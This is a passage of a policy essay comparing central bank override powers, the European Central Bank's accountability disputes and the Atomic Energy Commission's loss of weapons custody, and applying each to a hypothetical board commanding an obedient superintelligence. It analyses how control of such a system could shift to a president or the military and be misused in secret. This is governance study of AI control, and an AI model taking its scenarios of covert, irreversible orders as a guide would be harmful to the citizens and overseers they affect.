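Cases of open disagreement are better evidence. The Reserve Bank of Australia held its interest rate at 4.35 per cent throughout 2024, while the Greens were demanding that the government overrule it, and did not cut the rate until February 2025. This favours the first explanation, but not decisively. The rate had peaked about a percentage point lower than in Britain or the United States, and the Bank might have quietly made a concession earlier.

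Governments can also get their way without using a written power. Crow fell out with an incoming finance minister, Paul Martin, and left when his term ended in early 1994, so Martin needed no directive. In 1990 Chancellor Kohl overruled the Bundesbank on currency union without any override clause. In 2022 Pierre Poilievre, then a candidate to lead Canada's Conservatives, promised to fire the governor if he became prime minister, according to Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability*. A written power makes overruling the bank harder only if ministers cannot easily go around it. Daly's *Central Bank Independence* raises the possibility that where Canadian law provides a formal way to direct an agency, ministers cannot lawfully use any other.

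### A clause for the model board

An obedient superintelligence could have standing instructions to reject any order from the president that did not meet the clause's conditions. The written procedure would then be the president's only way to overrule the board, and a telephone call like those Nixon made to Burns would work only if it swayed the board's members. The table sets out one possible clause.

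| | Central bank law | Clause for the model board |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule | Canada: the finance minister, with the cabinet's approval | The president, by signed order, after the board has refused a written request |
| What the order can contain | Canada: specific terms for a stated period | One specific instruction, which cannot change the system's prohibitions, the board's membership or this clause |
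| What the public learns | Australia: the order and both sides' statements | At once, that an order exists, its general subject and its expiry date; also the full text and the board's reply, unless they are classified |
| Who sees the secret parts | Britain, for bank rescues: two committee chairs | Senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, at once |
| How long it lasts | Britain: 28 days without parliament's approval, three months at most | Seven days unless Congress passes a law to extend it, three months at most |

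Britain's 28-day limit excludes time when parliament is dissolved or on a long break, so a direction issued at the start of an election campaign could last until after the vote. To avoid this gap, the model board's seven days would have to be calendar days. Section 19 also suspends the Bank's legal objectives while a direction is in force. A similar rule for a superintelligence would free it from its mandate when the president had taken control.

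Rasminsky expected a governor who was overruled to resign, and in Canada that resignation warns the public. On the model board, resigning would be harmful, because if four of the seven members left in protest, the president could nominate a new majority. Members who object should stay, record their dissent and resume command when the order expires.

A U.S. president who could lawfully dismiss the whole board would have little reason to use the clause. It would be more useful in countries whose constitutions allow board members real protection from dismissal.

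### Secret orders and permanent effects

If the president overruled the board and ordered the superintelligence to disable a rival's radar, the public would learn only that the president had issued an order on a military subject. People couldn't judge from that whether the board had been right to refuse. The few legislators who read the order could complain to the president in private, but the president could ignore them with little political risk.

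Secrecy would also make the record of non-use worthless as evidence. Salib and Skinner observe that the Treasury could have used its 1946 power without outsiders knowing, because no law required an announcement. The model board's clause would at least reveal the number of orders. A president might still object that announcing even one order would alert the enemy, as Dalton's argument about wartime secrecy implies.

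Publishing the order later would help only a little. Canada's central bank can delay disclosing certain emergency purchases until its governor thinks the news will no longer add to market stress. A president with similar discretion could delay forever, so the law would have to set the date. But if the date were ten years away, the president would have left office before voters could respond.

Even immediate publicity is a weak deterrent when an order's effects are permanent. A government that forced a reckless cut in interest rates could reverse it the next month, before most of the inflation arrived. But in the seven days before an order expired, a superintelligence would have ample time to destroy a rival's missiles or give the police a list of every opposition supporter, and neither could be undone. The president might not even lose support, since an attack on a feared rival could be very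 popular.

The clause would work best for public disputes over reversible decisions, such as how to divide the system's time between medical research and energy. Before the system did anything permanent, the president would need someone else's consent, which would cause delays in an emergency. Someone would also have to decide which orders were reversible. A president would be tempted to call an attack on a foreign network temporary to avoid seeking consent, and the board to call any order it disliked permanent.

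## The European Central Bank and the democratic deficit

The governments of Canada, Australia and Britain can each overrule their central bank by written order, but the countries that use the euro have given up that power. No minister or parliament can give the European Central Bank (ECB) an order, and no ordinary law can change its objective. It is probably the central bank most strongly protected from political control, and its record shows what citizens lose when nobody they elect can direct an agency or change its task.

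### What the treaty protects

Article 130 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* forbids the bank's decision-makers to "seek or take instructions" from any government or EU institution, and commits governments not to try to influence them. The treaty makes stable prices the bank's primary objective. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger price stability. Every EU member state, including those that do not use the euro, would have to agree to change these objectives, whereas an ordinary majority in the German parliament could have rewritten the Bundesbank's mandate.

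The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates. It consists of six executives, whom the heads of government appoint for single eight-year terms, and the governors of the national central banks. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove an executive, and only if the bank asks. National governors can appeal their dismissal to the same court. When Latvia barred its governor from office in 2018 during a bribery investigation, the court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not given it enough evidence.

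In return, the bank must submit an annual report to the European Parliament, and its president answers questions from a parliamentary committee four times a year. *No Epistocracy without Representation* (Lord, 2018) treats this "monetary dialogue" as one of several steps by which the bank acquired ties to elected representatives. The hearings resemble the Federal Reserve chair's appearances before Congress, but Congress can amend the Federal Reserve's mandate. The European Parliament cannot change the ECB's mandate, cut its budget or dismiss its president.

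The mandate is also vague. The treaty does not define price stability, so in 1998 the bank defined it as inflation below 2 per cent, and in 2003 it changed this to "below, but close to" 2 per cent. De Boer and van 't Klooster (2020) point out in *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* that German law listed in detail which assets the Bundesbank could trade, whereas the ECB's statute allows nearly any marketable asset. The main limit is a ban on buying debt directly from governments, but the bank may buy government bonds from investors. The bank can therefore change what its mandate means in practice, although elected politicians can hardly change the mandate itself.

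### The letter to Italy

In the summer of 2011, investors doubted that Italy would repay its debts and wanted more than 6 per cent interest to hold its bonds. If Italy had had its own currency, its central bank could have ended the panic by buying the bonds, according to *Dear Prime Minister* (2018), an article in the left-wing American magazine Jacobin. Because Italy used the euro, it could only hope that the ECB would buy them.

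On 5 August the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, then governor of Italy's central bank, wrote secretly to Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi. They told him that the Governing Council considered "pressing action" essential. A newspaper later published the letter under the headline *Trichet e Draghi* (2011). The Independent reported that they wanted Italy to balance its budget by 2013, a year ahead of schedule, mainly through spending cuts. They also wanted Italy to open up its public services and overhaul its rules on pay bargaining and employment. BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* adds that they set a deadline of the end of September. They suggested that the government act by decree and have parliament ratify the measures afterwards.

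Two days later the ECB (2011) publicly welcomed the reforms that Italy and Spain had announced and called their swift implementation "essential". The next morning it began buying both countries' bonds. ForexLive (2011), citing a newspaper, reported that the letter had not given even a "minimal signal" that the bank would buy bonds in exchange for reforms. But Berlusconi knew that the bank could start or stop buying as it pleased, so he could see the connection without a written offer.

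The bank had some reason to want commitments, because its purchases would let Italy borrow more cheaply and so reduce the pressure to reform. Later that month, Berlusconi's coalition dropped a planned tax on high earners. But Italian parties fight elections over whether to cut spending or raise taxes and how easily employers can dismiss staff. The bank took a position on these questions in private, with no mandate over labour law. In November Berlusconi lost his majority and resigned. Mario Monti, an economist who had never held elected office, replaced him.

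A board in command of a superintelligence could use the same method without exceeding its legal powers. Without giving any order, it might tell a state governor that the system would help repair the power grid once the state had changed its planning laws.

### "Whatever it takes"

By July 2012 Spain was paying more than 7 per cent to borrow for ten years, and investors feared that some countries would leave the euro. On 26 July Draghi, by then the ECB's president, told a conference in London that within its mandate the bank was ready "to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro". In September the bank announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), which allowed it to buy unlimited amounts of a country's bonds with one to three years left to run if the country first accepted conditions from the euro area's rescue fund. Borrowing costs fell sharply, and the bank has never had to buy a bond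 under the programme.

De Boer and van 't Klooster consider OMT an improvement on the bank's conduct in 2011. Under OMT, finance ministers, who answer to their national parliaments, had to approve the conditions, whereas earlier the bank seems to have set informal conditions of its own.

The decision to intervene was still the bank's. It argued that unfounded fears had raised interest rates in some countries so far that its policy no longer took effect there, which made it harder to keep prices stable. De Boer and van 't Klooster think this argument is defensible, but that the bank could have defended doing nothing equally well. The treaty's drafters had assumed that limits on government borrowing would prevent such a panic, so they wrote no instructions for one. The Governing Council therefore had to decide how high a country's borrowing costs could go, and in effect whether that country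 would go bankrupt.

### Greek banks in 2015

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that had promised to end the spending cuts its creditors required. Ten days later the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for its ordinary loans. Greek banks came to depend on emergency loans from Greece's central bank, and the ECB's Governing Council could limit these by a two-thirds vote. As worried savers withdrew their money, the council repeatedly raised the limit, which reached about €89 billion in June.

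On 27 June Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras called a referendum on the creditors' latest terms. The next day the council decided not to raise the limit again. Greece had to close its banks and restrict cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, with the banks still shut, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a new programme with similar demands. The council then raised the limit, and the banks reopened on 20 July.

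The bank's defenders say a central bank should lend only to solvent banks. Greek banks owned a lot of Greek government debt, and the government was about to miss a payment to the International Monetary Fund. More lending could have caused losses for taxpayers in other countries, whose parliaments had not agreed to the risk. The council also left the existing loans in place when it could have demanded repayment.

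These are good arguments, but they do not make the decision neutral. If the council had raised the limit, it would have helped Tsipras campaign against the creditors. By refusing, it let Greeks see during the campaign what life without the bank's support would be like. Once a country cannot function without something an agency controls, the agency affects politics even when it declines to act. If hospitals, courts and tax offices came to rely on a superintelligence, a board that suspended one of those services a week before an election would be in the same position.

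Högenauer and Howarth study both the bond purchases and the emergency loans, and conclude that the crisis weakened three traditional supports of the ECB's legitimacy. Its mandate became less clear, its policies more redistributive, and its decisions more political.

### Two courts and one bond-buying programme

Citizens could not vote against the bank's decisions, but they could sue. More than 35,000 people, including Peter Gauweiler, a conservative politician from Bavaria, joined a German case against OMT. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court indicated that OMT probably exceeded the bank's mandate, but before deciding, it asked the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling for the first time.

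The Court of Justice upheld the programme in *Gauweiler* (2015). It held that a measure's objective and tools determine whether it is monetary policy, whatever its side effects. Because the decisions were technical, the court gave the bank wide discretion and checked mainly that it had made no obvious errors and had given adequate reasons. The German court accepted the result in 2016.

The next case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). Short-term interest rates were already close to zero and inflation was still below target, so in 2015 the bank began buying government bonds to lower long-term rates as well. It had bought about €2.1 trillion of them by November 2019. The Court of Justice approved the programme in *Weiss* (2018), but on 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that judgment.

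The dispute was over proportionality, the principle that a public body should not do more harm than its aim justifies. The Court of Justice had asked whether the purchases could raise inflation, whether a milder measure would work, and how the bank had limited its risk of losses. The court had not weighed the purchases' wider economic effects. *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its judgment, lists several of these effects: the programme made government borrowing cheaper, strengthened commercial banks, reduced the returns on savings, affected tenants and homeowners, and kept unviable companies in business. The German judges found no sign that the ECB had balanced these effects against the benefit of higher inflation, so they held that it had exceeded its powers.

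Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also held that the Court of Justice of the European Union had exceeded its powers. This was the German court's first such ruling, according to *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (Böttner, 2021). But it rejected the claim that the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme illegally financed governments. It gave the bank three months to show that the programme's side effects were not disproportionate. Otherwise, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part.

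Three days later the Court of Justice replied that it alone could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. The ECB satisfied the German judges without formally obeying them. According to the published account of its June 2020 meeting, it discussed proportionality and concluded that the economy would have fared much worse without the purchases. The German government and parliament also received supporting documents and declared themselves satisfied, and the Bundesbank continued its purchases. In 2021 the German court rejected requests to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission had begun legal proceedings against Germany over the ruling but dropped them that December, after Germany affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

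The lawsuit made the bank explain who gained and who lost from its policy. De Boer and van 't Klooster welcome that but argue that courts cannot supply the missing democratic consent. Judges are unelected too, and German judges were ruling on a policy for the whole euro area. Many of those who sued were conservatives who disliked the bank's new role, and the expert witnesses came largely from German finance. In its June account the bank itself conceded that people might give "different weights" to the benefits and side effects. Training as a central banker or a judge does not determine which weights are right.

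### Legitimacy from results and from participation

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A government can earn acceptance by solving people's problems, which he called output legitimacy, or by letting people take part in decisions, which he called input legitimacy. Independent agencies rely mostly on output legitimacy.

The ECB's results are respectable but mixed. Inflation averaged a little under 2 per cent in the euro's first two decades. By the bank's own estimate, its asset purchases created millions of jobs. But inflation stayed below 1 per cent from mid-2013 until late 2016, well short of the target, and exceeded 10 per cent in October 2022. Unemployment in Greece passed 27 per cent in 2013, although Greek governments and the other creditors share the blame.

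People disagree about how much unemployment to accept for stable prices, and therefore about whether this record is good enough. Elections exist partly to settle such disagreements, so good results cannot fully replace participation. Results would be an even weaker basis for the authority of a board commanding a superintelligence, because the board could use the system to shape what the public learned about those results.

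Defenders of the ECB reply that voters chose its independence and benefit from it. In referendums in 1992, Irish and French voters approved the treaty that created the euro, and elected parliaments ratified it in most other countries. Danish voters rejected it, and Denmark won the right to stay out of the euro. A democracy can bind itself, as it does when it adopts a constitution. In recent surveys, about four in five people in the euro area supported the currency.

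The strength of this reply depends on what the voters agreed to. In 1993 Germany's Constitutional Court accepted the bank's independence as a modification of democracy because it expected the bank only to keep the currency stable. Nobody who voted in 1992 was asked about unlimited bond purchases or Italian labour law. The French vote was close, at 51 per cent to 49, and everyone who voted in it is now at least 52. Younger voters who want a different mandate have to persuade 27 governments.

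Elected politicians are partly responsible for the gap. De Boer and van 't Klooster identify several steps politicians could take without changing the treaty. National ministers could define more exactly what the ban on financing governments covers. They could also work with the European Parliament to amend the list of tools the bank may use. Politicians have shown little interest, perhaps because it suits them to let the bank make unpopular decisions.

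### When a mandate runs out

The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster argues that an elected government may delegate some political choices if it can show that better decisions make up for its loss of control. In 1964 the economist Paul Samuelson told Congress that a truly independent central bank had no place in American life. Van 't Klooster objects in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* that a strict rule against delegation would itself restrict democracy, because voters who wanted an independent bank could not have one.

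Before 2008 many people accepted that independent central banks met this test, and he takes no position on whether they were right. The ECB had one main tool and a fairly uncontroversial target, so governments seemed to give up little. Since then it has had to choose among many tools that favour different people. When it bought corporate bonds to lower interest rates, these included bonds from the airline Ryanair, the luxury group LVMH and an Austrian gambling company. It aimed to buy in proportion to the market, which seemed neutral, but companies that emit a lot of carbon issue more bonds for their size, so the policy made borrowing cheaper for them in particular. Favouring clean energy instead would also have been a political choice, and the bank's mandate did not specify which to make.

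Van 't Klooster argues that the bankers' expertise also no longer matched their job. They knew how interest rates affect prices, but that did not qualify them to judge how much inequality was acceptable. Because their mandate was about prices, they had to present any concern about inequality as an argument about inflation, which made their public reasoning less honest.

The ECB operated for about ten years before it faced events its mandate did not anticipate. A mandate for commanding a superintelligence would probably have this problem much sooner, because the legislators who wrote it could not foresee most of what the system would be able to do. If the board filled the gaps itself, it would soon be working mainly from its own interpretations.

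### Tucker's principles and the model board

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed the most detailed test of when a democracy should delegate power to an independent agency. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, starts from the fact that voters can dismiss a bad government without losing faith in the system of government. They cannot vote out an independent agency, so its failures may discredit the whole system. He thinks expertise alone never justifies independence, since experts could publicly advise a politician who then makes the decision. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, adds that economic arguments are far from enough to justify an independent central bank.

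Some of his principles concern whether to delegate, and others concern how to do it. The table applies them to the model board and to a board that only guards a short list of prohibitions. It includes a requirement for trusted tools that appears in *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of the book.

| Tucker's principle | The model board | A board that only guards prohibitions |
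|---|---|---|
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | Fails, because people agree on "security and welfare" only until someone has to define it | Passes for a ban on tampering with votes; doubtful for a formula to share revenue |
| Politicians cannot make the promise credible themselves | Passes | Passes |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values | Fails | Mostly passes, if the legislature writes the list |
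| People have good reason to expect the tools to work | Fails, because nobody knows which goals would turn out well | Passes, if the system reliably refuses forbidden orders |
| The legislature sets a clear objective and can monitor it | Fails | Passes where an auditor can compare orders with the list |
| Members deliberate and have one vote each | Passes | Passes |
| The agency limits freedom no more than its purpose requires | Fails, because the design sets no such limit | Mostly passes, because the board can only block orders |
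| The agency publishes how it will use its discretion | Fails | Passes, if it explains how it reads each prohibition |
| The legislature learns enough to decide whether to keep the agency | Fails | Partly passes, because evidence of a breach may be secret |
| The law says in advance what happens in an emergency | Fails | Fails until the law says who may lift a prohibition |
| Separate committees handle separate missions | Fails | Passes, because it has one mission |

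A better-drafted law could correct several of the model board's failures. It could require the board to publish its operating principles, testify in closed session about secret orders, and divide military and civilian work between two committees. It could also specify what the board should do when events exceed its mandate. Tucker thinks that an agency should consult elected politicians before using its powers in ways the public and legislators never contemplated, and that the ECB should have done so. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending under a 1932 law raises the same problem.

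However the law is drafted, a board that sets the system's goals will make choices about distribution and values. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of what a legislature should keep. If the board had the system work on cancer before cheaper energy, or watch the border more closely than tax evasion, the board would be making choices as important as those. The political theorist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for letting experts make such choices on the grounds that they are wiser than voters.

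Most democracies accept that constitutional courts decide questions of value, such as abortion, but those courts are more constrained than the agency's board would be. They wait for someone to bring a case, publish their reasons, and depend on other officials to carry out their rulings. The board could act whenever it liked, in secret, through a system that would obey it at once.

Tucker also makes an argument that favours taking command away from the president. He defends central bank independence as part of the separation of powers, since a government that controls the creation of money can raise funds through inflation without asking the legislature. A president who commanded a superintelligence might similarly need much less of the money and staff that legislatures now vote on. This is a strong reason not to let the president command the system alone, but it does not show that an independent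 board should command it. Tucker mentions a committee of Congress as an alternative to an independent central bank.

One way to narrow the mandate would be for a legislature to set the superintelligence's main goals each year and leave the board to choose the means, much as Britain's Treasury tells the Bank of England at least once a year what price stability means. This would only partly address the problem of values. If the legislature asked for a fall in crime, the board could still choose between better street lighting and reading everyone's messages. A new majority would also change the goals after each election, which the board was meant to prevent.

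Limiting the board to prohibitions fixes most of the failures in the table, but an elected leader would still be in command and could do any harm the prohibitions did not cover.

A legislature could also give the board full command of one measurable task, such as defending hospitals and power stations against cyberattacks. The public agrees on that aim, and blackouts are easy to count. But it would be hard to keep the board to that task. An essay on Tucker's ideas, The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, points out that only politics can settle what counts as political, so the legislature would have to redraw the boundary as the system's abilities grew. A board protecting power stations might reasonably ask to inspect their suppliers, then the suppliers' employees. The ECB went from setting interest rates to asking for changes in Italian employment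 law within thirteen years, while its legal objective stayed the same.

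## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

From January 1947 the five civilian members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held, on the country's behalf, every American atomic bomb and nearly all the material and factories for making more. The law protected them from dismissal in the same words that had protected the members of the Federal Trade Commission. But the president always decided whether to use the bombs, and by 1967 the armed forces had arranged to take custody of all of them.

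### The Act of 1946

The army had built the first atomic bombs, and in 1945 it backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy in peacetime. Many scientists campaigned against the bill, and Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. The act gave them ownership of all fissile material, meaning the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and made it a crime to possess any without their permission. The president had to transfer all existing weapons to them. The commission would also make new weapons, pay for research, license other uses of atomic energy, set safety rules and decide which technical facts to keep secret.

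The commission's mandate was about as loose as an instruction to serve "the security and welfare of the people". The commission had to put the common defence first and, subject to that, improve public welfare, raise living standards, strengthen competition and promote world peace. Congress said in the Act that the effects of atomic energy on society could not yet be known, and it expected to revise the law.

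Congress kept a closer watch on the commission than it does on the Federal Reserve. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed". The armed forces had a liaison committee, which could take any disagreement with the commission to the heads of the War and Navy departments, who could take it to the president.

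### How independent the commissioners were

Commissioners served five-year terms, and once these were staggered, one expired each year. A president could therefore name a majority by the third year in office, which would take about seven years under the model board's schedule. The president also chose the chairman and the general manager, who ran the staff. Congress approved the commission's budget.

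The president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". No president appears to have tested this clause by firing a commissioner, and the courts might not have upheld it. The Supreme Court had upheld the same words in 1935 because it thought the Federal Trade Commission exercised no executive power, but the Atomic Energy Commission made bombs for the armed forces, which is hard to describe as non-executive work.

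Politicians could wear the commissioners down without dismissing them. The first five terms were all due to end in August 1948. Republicans controlled Congress and expected to win the presidency that autumn, so they declined to approve new five-year terms and extended the old ones only to June 1950. In May 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement" after a laboratory lost a bottle of uranium and a commission fellowship went to a Communist student. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that all but about four grams of the uranium turned up. Truman stood by Lilienthal, and the Joint Committee's majority cleared him after a summer of hearings. But the hearings left Lilienthal exhausted and his colleagues cautious, and he resigned within months.

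The president's powers under the Act limited the commission far more. Each year the president decided how much fissile material the commission would produce and whether it could make bombs. The president could also order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". The commission therefore owned the bombs but did not command them, because it had no means of using one and could not lawfully withhold one from the president.

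### Why Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands

The Act did not say who could order a nuclear attack. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, traces the president's claim to this power to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. That day, the army's chief of staff ordered that no more bombs be dropped on Japan without Truman's express authority. The National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule down in September 1948. No statute supported it, although the White House told reporters in 1950 that one did.

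Civilian custody helped Truman enforce this rule, since the armed forces could not use bombs they did not have. Military leaders had been asking for the bombs since the commission took over. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) sets out their case. They argued that forces needed the bombs close at hand to respond quickly, and that crews needed to practise with the weapons they would use. They also wanted a single chain of command, because when "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", confusion may keep someone from acting. Scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain.

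In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union began to blockade Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal took the request to Truman. Lilienthal argued that the bomb was no ordinary weapon and that its use would have far-reaching diplomatic effects. According to a meeting record in the National Security Archive, Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it. He refused the transfer.

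The commission won mainly because its interests matched the president's. Truman distrusted the generals' judgement and used a civilian agency to restrain them, but this arrangement did nothing to restrain Truman himself. Even the commission's custody of the weapons was partly a legal formality. According to the Department of Defense history, eleven commission employees at one permanent storage site worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs.

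### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American experts had expected. Some physicists, notably Edward Teller, urged the commission to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen, and the size of the explosion would depend on how much hydrogen the weapon carried.

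The commission turned to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chosen by the president. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war. The eight members who met on 29 and 30 October all opposed a crash programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Its objections were partly practical. The Super might cost more than atomic bombs for each square mile it destroyed, and the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a Super. The committee still wanted more fissile material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use.

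Its main objections were moral. Six members wrote that a weapon with no limit on its power might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

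The commissioners split three to two in their memorandum to Truman, Lilienthal's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), which reached him on 9 November. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against the weapon for the time being. Lilienthal thought it would add little to American strength and convince much of the world that the country had resigned itself to war. Smyth, a physicist, pointed out that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international control and, if that failed, to build the bomb. Dean argued that publicly renouncing it would offer the Soviet Union a monopoly.

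According to the memorandum, the commission ordinarily took full responsibility for decisions to develop new kinds of weapon. The commissioners passed this one to the president because the consequences were so great. They may have had little choice, since the Act required his consent to bomb production, but they also wrote that the decision was properly his.

On 18 November Truman referred the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Five days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. Lilienthal wanted the committee to examine such claims, but the commission's staff had trouble getting the information. Hewlett and Duncan report that the military could see all the commission's technical data but told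 the commission almost nothing about how it would use the Super. When the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of Oppenheimer's committee, Truman treated it as confidential advice, so Oppenheimer's committee could not respond.

The Joint Committee, which Congress had created to oversee the commission, also pressed it to build a larger weapon sooner. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 Act, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in favour of the Super. He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage.

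The three men met on the morning of 31 January 1950. Acheson proposed that the commission find out whether the weapon would work while the government reviewed its wider strategy. Lilienthal objected that the review should come first, because the country already relied too heavily on weapons of mass destruction. Acheson disagreed with little of this but thought Congress would not tolerate a delay. They then walked over to see Truman, who interrupted Lilienthal to say that the Russians' behaviour left no choice. The meeting ended in under ten minutes. Truman (1950) announced the decision the same day in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, as part of his responsibility as commander-in-chief.

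The new strategic review excluded the commission's chairman. Acheson gave three reasons: a five-member body was awkward to include, it might not rank with a government department, and it had a legal duty to tell the Joint Committee what it knew. That duty was one of the main ways Congress held the commission to account, and the president's advisers treated it as grounds for leaving the commission out. The review produced *NSC 68*, the secret National Security Council paper that argued for a large military build-up. Truman required the commission to settle the scale and pace of the hydrogen bomb programme jointly with the Defense Department. Foster later reminded the commission's chairman and the secretary of state of this requirement in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*.

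If the commission had been in command, its three-to-two vote would have stopped the programme, at least briefly. Strauss and Lilienthal soon left, and the extended terms ran out that June, so Truman could have appointed a majority that favoured the bomb within five months. Longer terms would have protected the vote, whether or not it was wise.

Historians still disagree about whether Oppenheimer's committee was right to advise against developing the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory that rivalled Los Alamos, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until November 1955. York thought the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet programme and still caught up without harming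 its security. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since waiting might have been safe even if it would not have persuaded Stalin to stop.

### How the armed forces gained custody

Early atomic bombs came in two parts, and a crew could insert the nuclear core shortly before use. So the commission could keep the cores while the armed forces kept everything else. The Korean War began to break up this arrangement. The stockpile figures in the table are approximate.

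| Date | What the armed forces received | US stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Bombs without cores, for bases in Britain and Guam and for aircraft carriers | 300 |
| Spring 1951 | Nine complete weapons, for Guam | 440 |
| June 1953 | Cores to match bombs on ships and at bases where the United States needed no other country's consent | 1,160 |
| February 1959 | All weapons at dispersed sites, including the largest | 12,300 |
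| March 1967 | Agreement to transfer all finished weapons | 31,000 |

Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, learned indirectly in April 1951 that the Joint Chiefs wanted complete weapons. He telephoned the White House, and Truman invited him to a meeting on 6 April. By the time Dean arrived, Truman had agreed to the transfer. The Department of Defense history reports that one commissioner by then regarded civilian custody as "an empty concept".

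Each transfer had sensible reasons. War plans called for a fast response, the Soviet arsenal was growing, and bomber crews in Guam could not wait for cores to cross the Pacific. New designs then sealed the core inside the weapon, so the commission could no longer keep the two apart. The President and the Bomb notes that Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. This gave officers more freedom in practice, although the president formally kept his authority.

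Custody became harder to define as the weapons spread to allied bases. At a hearing in February 1960, members of the Joint Committee asked how the United States would still possess a warhead once an allied pilot had taken off with it. Chet Holifield, the acting chairman, accepted that having a soldier guard a parked aircraft might count as custody but doubted that custody continued "after the wheels are up". In 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for weapons in Europe so that nobody could arm them without a code. The locks partly replaced the civilian custodian, but they enforced decisions by the president and the military chain of command and gave the commission no veto.

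The model board's control of a superintelligence could shrink in the same way. The armed forces might first ask for a copy of the system at one base for use in an emergency, and then for copies wherever a delay could lead to deaths. The board could approve each request for good reasons and eventually find that generals were giving most of the copies their daily instructions.

### A promoter that regulated itself

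The 1946 Act required the commission both to encourage atomic energy and to protect people from it. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, which left the commission promoting an industry it also regulated. Its main conflict of interest came from its own mandate, because every warning about radiation made its weapons tests and reactors harder to defend. At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, bankers on the regional boards bring in conflicts of interest from outside the agency.

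On 1 March 1954 the commission tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, but it had been outside. The commission did not publish a general account of fallout until February 1955. While preparing it, Strauss told the National Security Council (1955) that he had removed references to genetic effects from the draft because the government knew very little about them. Scientists did know little about these effects, but a public health agency might have seen that as a reason to warn people.

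Ranchers in Utah lost thousands of sheep after nuclear tests in neighbouring Nevada in 1953. The commission denied that fallout had killed the sheep, and the ranchers lost their lawsuit in 1956. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them concluded that government officials had deceived the court, but an appeals court overturned that finding. The dispute shows how hard it was for outsiders to challenge an agency that ran the tests, employed many of the experts and controlled the records.

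The commission sometimes kept secrets to avoid embarrassment as well as to protect the country. In April 1947 an officer at the commission wrote that documents about experiments on humans should stay secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Reactor safety involved few military secrets, but the commission was secretive about it too. In 1956 its own safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be sure that a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advisers' report from the public. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, but no one outside the plant was seriously harmed.

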